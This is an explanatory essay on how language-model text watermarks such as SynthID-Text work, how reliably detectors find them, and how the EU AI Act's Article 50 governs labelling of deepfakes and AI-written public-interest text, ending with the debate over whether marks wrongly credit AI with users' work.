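A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Anthropic gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", where "overcast" and "grey" are both likely and "sugary" is not. A random number normally determines which token is chosen, so a token with a probability of 60% is chosen 60% of the time.

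SynthID-Text replaces this last step with a knockout tournament:

1. The software combines the secret key with the last few tokens (four in Google's experiments) to produce a number called a seed. Anyone who has the key and the text can recalculate the seed later.
2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament. The scores are effectively coin flips, and they change when the preceding words change.
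3. The software draws several candidates according to the model's own probabilities. A likely word may come up more than once. A tournament of three rounds needs eight candidates.
4. The candidates meet in random pairs. In each pair, the one with the higher score for that round goes through, and a coin flip breaks ties.
5. The last candidate left becomes the next token.

The word "overcast" might score 1 after one phrase and 0 after another, so the watermark doesn't favour any word in general. Google's experiments used 30 tournament rounds. Drawing candidates for that many rounds would take about a billion draws per token, so the software calculates the result directly. On a small model this added 0.57% to the time per token. If the same four tokens come up again within a response, the software skips the tournament and draws normally, because repeating the same scores can push the text into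 loops.

To test a passage, the detector recalculates the seeds, scores each token in each round and averages the scores. Unmarked text should average about one half, because whoever wrote it chose the words without regard to the key. Marked text should average more, because tokens with high scores win matches. The detector needs the text and the key but not the model or the prompt.

### Changing the probabilities or only the randomness

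Some watermarks make a model more likely to produce certain words. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software uses a key to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list at each step, then raises the probability of every green token. If "grey" is green and "overcast" is red, the probability of "grey" might rise from 40% to 55%. This reduces the quality of the text by a small but measurable amount, because the text no longer follows the model's original probabilities. To check for the watermark, the detector counts the green tokens.

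Other schemes leave the probabilities alone and change only the source of the randomness. They derive from a proposal the computer scientist Scott Aaronson made in 2022. Anthropic compares them to a game of Monopoly in which the players use the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are effectively random for the players, but someone who knows pi can check afterwards whether its digits produced them.

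SynthID-Text does not change the model's word probabilities as long as exactly two candidates compete in each match. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%, and the two candidates are drawn using those probabilities. Both are "overcast" 36% of the time, and then it wins whatever the scores. The draws produce one of each 48% of the time, and each word wins half of those matches, averaged over all possible seeds. The total for "overcast" is therefore 36% plus 24%, or 60%, the model's original figure. With three candidates in a match, the total would fall to 58.8%. Dathathri and colleagues tested versions with more than two candidates, which give a stronger signal but somewhat lower quality. Gemini, Google's chatbot, uses the version with two.

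In this version, the guarantee covers each response separately. The same key gives the same scores wherever the preceding words are the same, so two people who enter the same prompt will get more similar answers than they otherwise would. Someone who asks for a title ten times might get less variety.

OpenAI's method, textGrain, also leaves the model's probabilities unbiased, according to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026). It sets an explicit limit on how much of the model's freedom of choice the watermark may use. A stricter limit keeps the answers more varied but makes the watermark harder to detect. *TextSeal2* (2026), by the developers of a competing method, reports that textGrain detected more watermarked text than the other methods compared at the same level of variety, but that it slowed generation.

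### A simplified example

In a simplified tournament with one round and two candidates, each token scores 0 or 1 with equal probability, and *c* is the probability that both candidates are the same token.

If the draws are the same, the tournament has nothing to decide, and the chosen token scores 1 half the time. If they differ, the chosen token scores 1 unless both candidates score 0, so it scores 1 three-quarters of the time. The overall probability of a 1 is therefore:

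c × 1/2 + (1 − c) × 3/4 = 1/2 + (1 − c)/4

With *c* = 0.6, marked text averages 0.60 and unmarked text 0.50. (The choice between "overcast" at 60% and "grey" at 40% is slightly freer, with *c* = 0.52.) Over 400 tokens, or about 300 words, the average for unmarked text has a standard deviation of 0.5/√400 = 0.025. A marked passage of that length should therefore score 4 standard deviations above the unmarked average, which unmarked text rarely does by chance.

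In code, a wrong token can break the program, so both draws will usually be the same. With *c* = 0.96, the average is only 0.51, which is 0.4 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. The signal grows with the square root of the length, so a program would need 40,000 tokens to stand out as clearly as 400 tokens of prose.

The table adds two more cases and the share of watermarked passages that a detector would find at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked text. The calculations treat the tokens as independent.

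| Passage | Expected average | Standard deviations above unmarked text | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens of prose, *c* = 0.6 | 0.60 | 2.8 | 70% |
| 400 tokens of prose, *c* = 0.6 | 0.60 | 4.0 | 96% |
| 400 tokens of code, *c* = 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 3% |
| 400 tokens by a person, 20 of them replaced by the model (*c* = 0.6) | 0.505 | 0.2 | 2% |

A real tournament has more rounds. Each adds evidence but also uses up some of the available choice, so later rounds add less and less. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next words, and that training on human feedback can narrow the choice further. Text watermarks could therefore become weaker as models improve, unless watermarking methods improve too.

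### What the score leaves out

The watermark signal grows with the number of words the model chose from several plausible options, but it does not show whose idea the text was. A story that a writer steered through forty prompts would get the same score as identical text generated from a one-line prompt.

If a writer dictates a sentence for the model to repeat, the model has almost no choice of words, so the sentence carries almost no watermark. If the writer supplies every argument but leaves the phrasing to the model, the watermark is about as strong as the phrasing allows. The detection score therefore reflects how much of the wording the model chose. Choosing the wording may be a minor part of the work in an essay valued for its research, but most of the work in a poem.

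The published method also carries no information about the user's identity. This is a design choice, because other watermarks can hold a short message such as an account number. A company could also identify customers without a message, by giving each one a different key and checking which key matches the text. Anthropic says nothing in its watermark or key can identify a user or a conversation. Nemecek and colleagues found no reason to doubt this but point out that outsiders cannot confirm it without an audit of the keys.

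### Claude since August 2026

Anthropic announced in August that every new Claude model would watermark all the text it generates, with no way for users to turn this off. The watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. It applies worldwide because, according to Anthropic, the company doesn't yet have a durable way to limit marking by region. It covers the Claude apps, the programming tool Claude Code, the API (through which other companies' software uses the model), and Claude models that customers rent through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

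Marking probably began with the first model that Anthropic launched after the law took effect. The Next Web wrote that it began on 2 August, but on 14 August Anthropic was still referring to "future Claude models".

Older models followed in stages. On 10 November, Anthropic listed text watermarks for 14 of its 18 models. By 3 December, the day after the grace period ended, it listed them for all 19 models then on its list, from the new Fable 5.2 back to Opus 3. For six of the older models, it warns that the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the default generation settings.

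Anthropic says a marked text "may have been processed by Claude", and that the test cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". Claude may have translated, summarised or converted someone else's work, and somebody may have changed the text or combined it with other material afterwards. A negative result does not rule out AI. The text could still come from ChatGPT, because the detector tests only for Anthropic's key, or from Claude if the passage is short.

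When the plan became public, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up, translate or format their own drafts could add an AI signature to them. How likely this is depends on the task. After a spelling check, nearly all the words are still the press officer's, as in the last row of the table above, and Anthropic says there may be too few corrections for the watermark to be detected. A translation carries the watermark throughout because Claude chooses every word. The Commission's Guidelines exempt both tasks from marking, but only the spelling check is likely to escape detection.

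Signed metadata doesn't depend on how many choices the model makes. Anthropic attaches it to files of supported types, such as PNG images, that Claude creates or processes. A file that Claude changed only slightly could therefore carry as clear a record as one it made from scratch, but the record shows only that Claude was involved.

### OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations" and sets out a phased introduction. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that eligible text from ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex would start to carry a watermark in the EU over the following weeks, on all subscription plans. API customers anywhere could turn the watermark on for selected models, but it would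 be off by default. It is unclear whether OpenAI had finished the EU introduction by 2 December.

OpenAI's approach puts more responsibility on its business customers than Anthropic's does. A company that builds a writing app on OpenAI's API has to turn on the watermark or mark the text some other way, while text from a current Claude model is already marked.

Reports conflict on whether Google watermarks its AI-generated text. The Next Web wrote in August that Google had not shipped text marking for the European rules, but noted that Gemini had used SynthID-Text since 2024. InfoQ (2026) reported in the same month that the watermark was part of Gemini's production systems, and *TextSeal2* still listed it as running there in October. Most likely, Google was already marking text in the Gemini apps and had not announced anything further for Europe. It is unclear whether text from its API and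 other products is also marked, since Google's own paper confirms only that text from the Gemini chatbots was in 2024.

There is even less information about xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and was not on the November list of signatories. *TextSeal2* did not include it among the companies that use a text watermark, but that doesn't prove xAI leaves its text unmarked.

| Company | Text watermark in early December 2026 | Who can test text for it | Published error rates |
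|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All 19 listed Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations and selected businesses | None found |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, in stages since October; optional in the API | Approved researchers and expert organisations | Yes, from its own tests |
| Google | Gemini apps since 2024; other products unclear | No public tool as of September | For the method on openly available models, not for Gemini |
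| xAI | Unclear | Unclear | None found |

No company in the table appears to offer a public text detector with published error rates. In August, Anthropic promised a detection API, but by December only selected businesses and the expert groups named in the Code, such as regulators and fact-checkers, could apply. OpenAI says it has kept its text detector off the public web because it could miss watermarks or produce false positives. Both companies let anyone check files, Anthropic through a free tool for signed metadata and OpenAI through a website for images and audio.

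The Code allows companies to restrict text detectors in this way, so the restrictions don't show that anyone has broken the rules. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Aaronson, one of the technique's inventors and a former OpenAI employee, was pleased that the law had passed but regretted the lack of effective detection tools for the public. The investor Bill Gurley had complained in August that if only Anthropic could read the mark, the company would be "judge, jury, and prosecutor". The private preview addresses his complaint only partly, because Anthropic still runs the detector and decides who may use it. Nemecek and colleagues add that a person whose text is wrongly flagged can challenge the result only with the same company's tools.

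### Does the watermark make the text worse?

Google ran the largest test of how watermarking affects quality on its live chatbot, Gemini. It sent a random share of users' queries to a watermarked version and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared how often people clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Across about 20 million responses, the watermarked version's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, differences small enough to be chance.

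Dathathri and colleagues also had people compare watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions from a collection of requests for simple explanations. The raters showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. The test used Gemma, a small model that anyone can download, and Google published the ratings.

Thumbs-up ratings are a crude measure. The rates count only users who clicked a button, and many never do, so the result rests on far fewer than 20 million ratings. A user may also like an answer without noticing a subtle error or a flatter phrase. Nemecek and colleagues note that Google ran the test itself, reported only totals, and tested only the version that leaves the probabilities unchanged. For that version, the mathematics already predicts no loss in any single answer. The result is good evidence that the software works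 as designed, but it doesn't measure the loss of variety between answers.

Anthropic says its internal tests found that the watermark had no effect on content, creativity or readability, but its August explanation gives no figures. Many users were unconvinced and worried mainly that the watermark would damage computer code. Nobody outside the company can test the watermark's effect directly, because Anthropic offers no unmarked version of Claude for comparison.

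Nemecek and colleagues tested the watermark using Google's published software and two openly available models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 open-ended prompts, they generated an answer with the watermark, one without it, and a second unmarked answer from a different random starting point. They used the second unmarked answer to measure how much two ordinary answers differ, and compared the watermark's effect with that difference.

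The researchers found no loss of quality in watermarked prose. The average change in perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to another language model, was −0.3% for both models. Changing only the random starting point moved Llama's perplexity by 1.5%. An AI judge that didn't know which answer was watermarked rated most pairs as ties and gave the watermarked answers overall win rates of 50.1% and 51.5%, within the range the researchers had set in advance as equivalent. An AI judge may miss things a careful reader would notice, but this result agrees with Google's human ratings.

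The results for code were mixed. On 364 programming problems with ten attempts each, Gemma's programs passed their tests 61.8% of the time with the watermark and 61.4% without it. Llama's pass rate fell from 63.8% without the watermark to 60.7% with it. Chance would not easily explain this drop, and the random starting point had no comparable effect. Users therefore had some reason to worry about code, though the effect was small.

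Claude's result could be better or worse. Anthropic says it doesn't apply the watermark to text that has to be exact, which should protect most code. But Nemecek and colleagues point out that no company has disclosed whether it turns the watermark off when the model has too little choice of words, or where it sets that threshold.

### How often detectors find the mark

The same experiment measured detection, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked text. The detector found 39% of marked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. These rates are well below those in the simplified example, even though the real tournament has more rounds. The models probably had less freedom in choosing words than *c* = 0.6 implies.

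For code, detection was close to chance. Given one marked and one unmarked program at random, the detector scored the marked one higher only 55% of the time for Gemma and 57% for Llama, where guessing would give 50%. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were character-for-character identical with and without the watermark. The programs were also short, with fewer than 1% of Gemma's reaching 200 tokens.

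Watermarks are hard to detect in code, but the Commission's Guidelines exclude source code from the marking duty. Nemecek and colleagues regard this weakness as a problem for providers, who, in their view, must make code detectable like any other output. Under the Guidelines, the weakness matters mainly for factual prose with little room for variation, which the duty covers.

OpenAI reports much better figures for textGrain. On psychology texts, its detector found about 80% of marked passages at 200 tokens and 95% at 400, also with a 1% target for false positives. Detection was "substantially lower" for subjects such as mathematics, where there is less choice of words. The two results are hard to compare because the models, texts and methods all differ. The independent test also used the simplest detector, a plain average, while Google's software includes one that learns from examples how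 to weigh the scores. Neither result covers Claude or Gemini.

Even on OpenAI's figures, a detector would miss one in five watermarked passages of 200 tokens, the length at which the Code begins to require a watermark. Detection also becomes less reliable when people rewrite the text.

### What a false positive rate means

Even when a detector has a 1% false positive rate, much more than 1% of the texts it flags can be unwatermarked. Suppose a university tests 1,000 essays of about 400 tokens, and students generated 20 of them with a model that watermarks its output. At OpenAI's best detection rate of 95%, the detector would flag 19 of those 20. It would also flag about 10 of the 980 unwatermarked essays by chance, so about a third of the flagged essays would have no watermark.

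At a 1% false positive rate, a detector that checks a million unmarked texts wrongly flags about 10,000 of them. OpenAI raised this problem of scale in 2024, when it explained why it was withholding an earlier text watermark. A stricter threshold reduces false positives but misses more marked text. In the simplified example, reducing the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would lower detection at 400 tokens from 96% to about 82%. Google's published detector can also return "uncertain" instead of classifying every text as marked or unmarked.

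Chance is one source of wrong accusations, and mixed text is another. If someone writes an essay alone and then asks a model to improve it, the result is partly marked. Published error rates, however, mostly come from comparing fully marked text with unmarked text. Nemecek and colleagues found little evidence on mixed text, and no company that had reported error rates across the users of a deployed system.

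### Languages and non-native writers

The AI Act applies in all 24 official languages of the EU, but most evidence on watermarks comes from English. Dathathri and colleagues report that SynthID-Text performs consistently across languages. Nemecek and colleagues cite later evaluations in 11 languages, in which text quality and detection rates both varied. The later evaluations covered other models and conditions, so both findings may be right for the systems tested. No company has published results by language for its own chatbot.

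One likely cause is the way models divide text into tokens. *Who Gets Flagged?* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) explains that many systems store common English words as single tokens but break words in other scripts into several. The same paragraph can therefore give a detector different amounts of evidence in Greek and in English. The paper reviews seven widely used sets of tests for watermarks in text, images, audio and video. Only one, for audio, reported results by language or population group, and the three for text used only English, so a detector could do well on all three and still work poorly in Bulgarian.

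Style-based detectors wrongly flag non-native writers of English more often than native writers, because non-native writers tend to use a smaller, more predictable vocabulary. A watermark detector doesn't measure style, so it shouldn't have this particular bias. But *Who Gets Flagged?* describes 2025 research in which Xie compared essays by native and non-native speakers who had used AI within the same rules. The AI had changed more of the non-native speakers' words, so their essays carried stronger watermarks and detectors flagged them more often.

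Xie counted these as false positives because the students had followed the rules. Many of the detections were technically correct, though, because the model had chosen some of the words. It would be accurate to report that such an essay "may have been processed by" the model. A teacher who took that to mean "written by" the model would wrongly accuse the student, and would do so more often with students writing in a second language.

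## When readers must be shown a label

Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes and AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Other content can appear without a label, even if AI produced all of it. For example, the story that a writer steered through forty prompts needs a machine-readable mark but no label.

### What counts as a deepfake

Article 3(60) defines a deepfake as a picture, sound recording or video that AI has produced or altered. It must resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and wrongly seem "authentic or truthful" to a person. Text can't be a deepfake. The European Commission divides the definition into four elements, all of which must be present.

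The first is resemblance. The content must be very similar to its subject but need not be identical, and the deployer has to compare their distinctive features objectively.

The Commission reads the second element, "existing", most broadly, to cover anything that exists, could plausibly exist or could have existed. An invented woman in an invented kitchen therefore counts if she looks real, but a dragon does not, nor does an elephant driving a car. Before July, legal scholars disagreed about whether the definition was limited to identifiable people, places and events, according to *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026). The Commission relies on the purpose of the rule, since an invented witness can deceive people just as well as a copy of a real one. That is sensible policy, but it gives the word "existing" little effect, and a court could prefer a narrower reading.

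The third element, the list of subjects, covers almost everything. "Objects" include buildings, artworks and consumer goods, and "entities" are animals and other non-human living things.

The last element of the definition is that the content would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Authenticity concerns where the content came from and how it was made, and truthfulness concerns whether what it shows is correct. A false appearance of either is enough, so an accurate AI picture of yesterday's flood can be a deepfake if viewers would take it for a photograph. The assessment depends on the audience the deployer can reasonably foresee, including any children or older people in it, and on what that audience expects. The deployer's intentions are irrelevant. Photorealism makes content more likely to be a deepfake but is not decisive.

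The Commission's examples show roughly where it draws the line:

| Deepfake | Not a deepfake |
|---|---|
| Two real footballers in front of what looks like a stadium | A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower |
| The cloned voice of a podcast's regular presenter discussing the news | A replicated voice for a character in an audiobook, if nobody is deceived about the narrator |
| A lifelike avatar of a chief executive congratulating the staff | A cartoon version of an existing picture of a historical event |
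| A product that looks better than it does in real life | A real car against an AI-generated background, if the advertisement doesn't mislead anyone about the car |

Small changes to a picture, such as removing a passer-by or correcting the colours, usually don't make it a deepfake. The Commission is stricter about news photographs, where substantial changes to the background may be enough.

The law firm Reed Smith points out that the legal term "deepfake" covers much more than the impersonation or malice the word suggests in everyday use, and that it applies regardless of consent. A company that clones an actor's voice with the actor's agreement may still have to label the recording. As with marks, the amount of human work also makes no difference.

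### Art, satire and fiction

A lighter rule applies when a deepfake is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work or programme". The deployer must still disclose it, but in a way that does not spoil the display or enjoyment of the work. A film with an actor digitally made to look younger and a humorous picture of a real politician in an absurd scene both qualify.

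The word "evidently" limits the rule considerably, because the audience must be able to recognise the kind of work from its style, its setting or their own expectations. The European Commission holds that a work that is both creative and informative should be treated as informative and carry the normal label. It accepts that plainly creative or fictional advertisements may qualify in limited cases, though Reed Smith considers advertising unlikely ever to do so.

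Under the Code, the label for such a work can sit next to the picture, on an exhibition leaflet, on a ticket or on the packaging. Bontcheva and colleagues also mention opening and end credits. Reed Smith lists end credits among the suitable places, but Orrick says they are not sufficient alone. Orrick's view fits the Act better, because people must receive the information no later than their first exposure to the deepfake, and end credits appear after they have watched it.

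### Text on matters of public interest

For text, the duty applies only if three conditions are met.

A label is required only for published text, meaning text that a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read. An article behind a paywall is published, but a message to a small private group or a notice on a company's internal network is not. The requirement depends on the date of publication, so a text generated in July 2026 needed a label if it first appeared in September.

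The text must also aim to inform the public, by communicating knowledge, opinions or facts, and it must concern a matter of public interest. The European Commission interprets this to include politics, public services, justice, health, the environment, consumer safety and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might debate. Local matters count. The Commission's examples include a summary of an article about a town council's decision, a lifestyle article comparing diets for people with a particular disease, and a listed company's report to investors.

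The duty does not cover fantasy novels, a consultant's advice to a client, or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it. It also does not cover product descriptions, unless they make claims about matters such as health, safety or sustainability.

### The exception for reviewed text

Even a text that meets all three conditions needs no label if it has "undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and if a person or organisation also "holds editorial responsibility" for publishing it.

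Human review means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of the text. Checking the facts is the minimum. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on grounds of substance, and exercises that power in practice. The European Commission rules out several cheaper substitutes:

- a check of spelling and grammar only
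- an editorial policy that nobody applies to the text
- review by another AI system
- a quick approval by an editor who has not engaged with the content

The exception no longer applies if an AI system makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off.

Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review. The name and contact details of whoever holds it, or of the relevant office, should be easy for the public to find, for example in a website's legal notice.

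Commitment 4 in Section 2 of the Code turns these requirements into procedures. Media companies that already follow editorial standards under media law may rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories need a policy that identifies the responsible person or organisation and describes the staff and steps that ensure texts are reviewed before publication. They don't have to document the review of each text, which keeps the burden low but may leave an authority with little evidence that anyone read a particular article.

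### Who answers for the text

A newspaper can therefore publish an entirely AI-generated article without telling its readers that AI wrote it, provided that an editor has checked it and the publisher takes responsibility for it. The editor doesn't have to change anything. The European Commission gives similar examples, including AI-generated safety warnings that a public official approves before release. But if the newspaper posts an AI summary that nobody has checked, the summary needs a label, even if a reporter wrote the original article without AI.

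The exception depends on whether someone has vouched for the text, not on who wrote it. A reader who finds an error in the unlabelled article can complain to the publisher, who cannot blame the software. The law holds people responsible for the text, but this does not make them its authors, just as an editor answers for a columnist's work without having written it.

The Commission states that a label does not affect whether content is illegal under other laws, so a newspaper that prints a false accusation against a mayor could face a claim with or without a label. Article 50 also places no duties or liability on AI systems. The product manager Gianna Brachetti-Truskawa therefore goes too far in her opinion, reported in PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026), that claiming the exception "transfers liability" to the publisher, while a label leaves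 liability with the AI system. Her other suggestion, to record who checked a text and why they were qualified, is more useful.

Deepfakes have no such exception. An editor who confirms that an AI-generated picture of a flood is accurate and accepts responsibility for it must still label it. This is probably because people treat a photograph as a record of what happened, and a generated picture is not such a record even if an editor has approved it.

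### The EU icons

Signatories to the Code use either a free EU icon or an equivalent label. In both cases the main visual element must be the capital letters "AI", unless national language law requires another abbreviation. For example, AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, describes a set of Slovenian-language icons in *Nabor ikon v slovenskem jeziku za označevanje vsebin, ustvarjenih z UI*.

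There are three icons. PayTechLaw's *EU AI Act new AI transparency icons explained* reproduces the wording on when to use them:

| Icon | Use |
|---|---|
| AI | AI was involved, or the deployer adds its own explanation |
| AI GENERATED | AI produced everything, with "no human-created elements or human editorial control (apart from prompting)" |
| AI MODIFIED | AI changed part of something that a person had already made |

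The words "apart from prompting" matter to the misattribution argument because they mean the result counts as fully AI-generated no matter how many prompts a person writes. Choosing among the drafts and rejecting most of them might amount to editorial control, but the wording leaves this unclear. "AI MODIFIED" wouldn't fit, because there was no human-made original to modify. A deployer in this position could use the basic icon and briefly explain the person's part.

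In user tests in several member states, people noticed all the designs easily, but better understood those with a word such as "modified". Even so, the Code encourages the extra word but does not require it. According to PPC Land, the law firm Bird & Bird gave one possible reason, which is that "generated" may suggest that a work has no human author, and this could count against copyright protection. The European Commission says that labelling a deepfake does not in itself affect its eligibility for copyright.

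Bontcheva and colleagues also state that the label is meant to show people only that AI generated or altered the content, not how trustworthy it is.

### Placement and timing

People must be able to recognise the label at once, without clicking or searching. The timing rule applies to each person separately, so a viewer who joins a live broadcast halfway through needs to be told as well. The Code's requirements vary by format:

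- Images: the label goes where nothing will cover it, such as the top right corner.
- Video: the label appears at the start, after advertising breaks and, where possible, at regular intervals.
- Audio: a short spoken notice comes first, with reminders in long or live recordings where appropriate.
- Text: the label goes above the text, near the headline or in a notice at the beginning. It can cover only the part that AI produced.

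The label must normally be embedded in the content itself, so that it is more likely to appear in a screenshot or shared clip. A sentence in the terms of use is not enough.

### Private users and platforms

The European Commission expressly lists people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and post them on social media among those covered by the exemption for personal use. A hobbyist's convincing video of a politician could therefore reach a million viewers without a label or a breach of Article 50(4), although other laws, such as defamation law, still apply. A platform or broadcaster that only passes on such a video isn't a deployer either.

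The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, separately requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks, such as those to elections and public safety. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure but does not strictly require them.

To examine what platforms do in practice, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube at the end of August 2026. They searched for 15 terms connected with public risks, such as "flood" and "war", and five connected with AI, such as "deepfake". Three of the researchers examined a random sample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform, using criteria based on the Commission's definition. They judged 177 to be wholly or partly generated or manipulated, and 75 of those to be deepfakes.

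Of the 43 deepfakes found by searching for risk terms, only 14 (33%) carried one of the platform's AI labels. A result from so few posts is consistent with a true labelling rate of about 20% to 48%. The researchers also counted only clear cases of AI content, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views where view counts were available.

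In a second test, they made 17 realistic images and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them to each platform that accepted the format. A day later, the platforms had automatically labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. Fifteen of the files carried machine-readable signals that free tools could find, so missing signals explain only some of the failures to label.

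The study shows that an unlabelled video on these platforms may well be a deepfake, but neither test measures compliance with Article 50(4). Some of the collected posts were up to three years old, and many of the people who posted them may have been private users with no duty to label anything.

### "AI-generated enough"

The researchers found the Commission's definition hard to apply and called its boundary highly subjective, especially for videos that mix real and generated scenes. The pairs who coded most of the sample agreed on 79% to 98% of posts, depending on the question, and settled the rest by discussion.

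Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, argues that this difficulty is built into the rules. Almost any video may now involve some AI, such as automatic subtitles or improved lighting, so asking only whether someone used AI makes little sense. It is better to ask whether AI "materially changes the communicative status of content", which roughly means whether it changes what viewers can take the content to be. Sekwenz's borderline cases include beauty filters, extended backgrounds and swapped faces.

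Sekwenz analysed the March draft of the Code, and the July Guidelines have since resolved part of the question. Under the Guidelines, cosmetic adjustments may count as minor, and background extensions in product advertising are likely to. A realistic swapped face would normally be a deepfake. But the classification still depends on context, and two careful deployers could reach different answers.

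Missing labels and false labels both cause harm. A false label could lead a platform to demote or remove authentic work, so Sekwenz wants people to receive an explanation and a real chance to appeal. Politicians may also dismiss genuine recordings as AI-generated.

Sekwenz also looked at the public database in which platforms report their moderation decisions. Between September 2023 and April 2026, platforms filed about 153 million reports tagged "synthetic media". Around 130 million were for removals, 19 million for demotions and 1.4 million, or less than 1%, for labels. The low share of labels doesn't mean that platforms rarely label, because, as Sekwenz warns, the database cannot show how often they label content without reporting it. The tag also doesn't prove that a platform acted because the content was synthetic. The upload test is far smaller, but it is better evidence on labelling.

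### Four cases

A publisher can release a novel written by an AI system without a label, because a novel is text and does not aim to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The Commission's example is a fantasy novel, but the same should hold for a realistic one that readers recognise as fiction. An unreviewed AI-generated book presenting facts about climate change would need a label. An AI-generated cover for the novel could need one if it showed a lifelike person whom buyers would take to be real.

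A travel agency advertises trips to Prague with a photorealistic AI picture of the Old Town Square, sunny and almost empty. This is a deepfake, since it resembles a real place and customers would take it for a photograph. It needs a normal label, because its purpose is commercial and nothing about it is evidently fictional. A carmaker that used an AI picture of the same square as the background for a real car would probably not need to label it, because the advertisement would not mislead anyone about the car. The company that decided how to use the AI must add the label. If the agency only commissioned the advertisement and left those decisions to an advertising firm, the firm must add it.

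A reporter uses a chatbot to turn notes from a council meeting into an article. An editor checks it against the minutes, corrects a figure and approves it, and the newspaper takes responsibility for it. The article needs no label, even though the chatbot wrote nearly every sentence. It would need one if the editor had corrected only the commas, or if an AI system had rewritten the opening after the editor approved it.

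A regional health authority uses a language model to write a daily bulletin on flu cases, which goes online automatically. Because the bulletin is published to inform the public about public health, it needs a label at the top. Naming a responsible official on the website doesn't change this, because nobody has reviewed the text. The authority could omit the label if a doctor checked the substance of each bulletin before publication and the authority took responsibility for it, even if the doctor made no changes.

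## The argument that marking credits the machine with the user's work

Many people who use AI in their creative work accept that the public needs protection from deepfakes, but still resent the words "AI-generated" when they apply to something of their own. In their view, the words give the credit to a piece of software. Few critics set out the whole argument, but it has three premises and a conclusion:

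1. To call an output AI-generated is to say that the AI made it.
2. Making something, in the sense that earns credit, takes intention and judgement.
3. Only the user supplies these, as a photographer does with a camera.
4. So the mark credits the wrong party.

Suppose an essayist wants to persuade a town to close its main street to cars. The essayist gives Claude the thesis, three reasons and a page of notes, and Claude returns a draft. The essayist finds the opening pompous and the second reason weak, asks for the shopkeepers' side, and keeps asking for changes through ten drafts. Although the essayist made every decision about what to keep, Claude wrote most of the sentences, so the essay carries a watermark. According to the misattribution argument, the watermark credits Claude with an essay that the essayist made.

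Different critics have supplied different steps of the argument. The blogger Downes (2026) states the first premise by calling the watermark "essentially a 'signature' attributing the content to a certain AI". A Claude user quoted in Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* gives the third, saying that they provided "the instructions, context, decisions, and countless refinements" and that Claude was just the tool. The public policy lecturer Lyn (2026) comes closest to the conclusion in *AI watermarks erase human authors twice, while claiming to protect authenticity*, writing that the mark "discounts the human who wrote the prompt".

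### The complaint before the AI Act applied

The complaint predates the marking duty. Axios' *Labeling won't solve AI's problems* (2023) argued that a "Created by ChatGPT" stamp is easy to demand when the chatbot wrote the whole essay, but that a choice between "human" and "AI" becomes inadequate once people use the tool to brainstorm, fill in an outline or touch up a final draft.

Photographers made the same complaint about Instagram in 2024, when the platform began adding "Made With AI" tags to their pictures. PetaPixel's *Instagram's 'Made With AI' Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go* (2024) describes Eric Paré, who makes pictures by moving lights in front of an open camera shutter. Instagram mistakenly tagged his work even though he had posted a photo of the back of his camera to show that the image was real. A writer for the photography site Fstoppers had a different complaint,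 having used AI to retouch one small area of a portrait, an edit that the ordinary clone tool could have made with a little more time. The tag correctly indicated that AI had been used, but it seemed to imply that AI had made the entire picture.

The misattribution argument concerns cases of the second kind, where AI did take part. Dave Lee describes another such case in the Deccan Herald. The photographer Matt Suess set off at 3:30 am to catch the sunrise over Canyonlands National Park in Utah, blended several frames to get the exposure right, and then used a generative tool in Photoshop. Lee contrasts Suess's photograph with a picture that took no human effort beyond thinking up a prompt.

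### Whether "AI-generated" names a maker

The first premise treats "AI-generated" as a statement about credit, but people often use causal verbs without praising or blaming the cause, as when they say that a storm destroyed a barn or that a generator generates electricity. "Written by AI" would suggest an author, and the premise would be much easier to defend if Article 50 used those words. Article 50 instead uses "artificially generated or manipulated", which describes how the content came about.

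The definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) supports this reading. It covers a machine-based system that infers from its input "how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". "Generate" has to mean the same thing for every item on that list. A system that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand generates a prediction, and using that word does not give the system credit. In this sense, the essay about the main street is AI-generated because its sentences came out of such a system.

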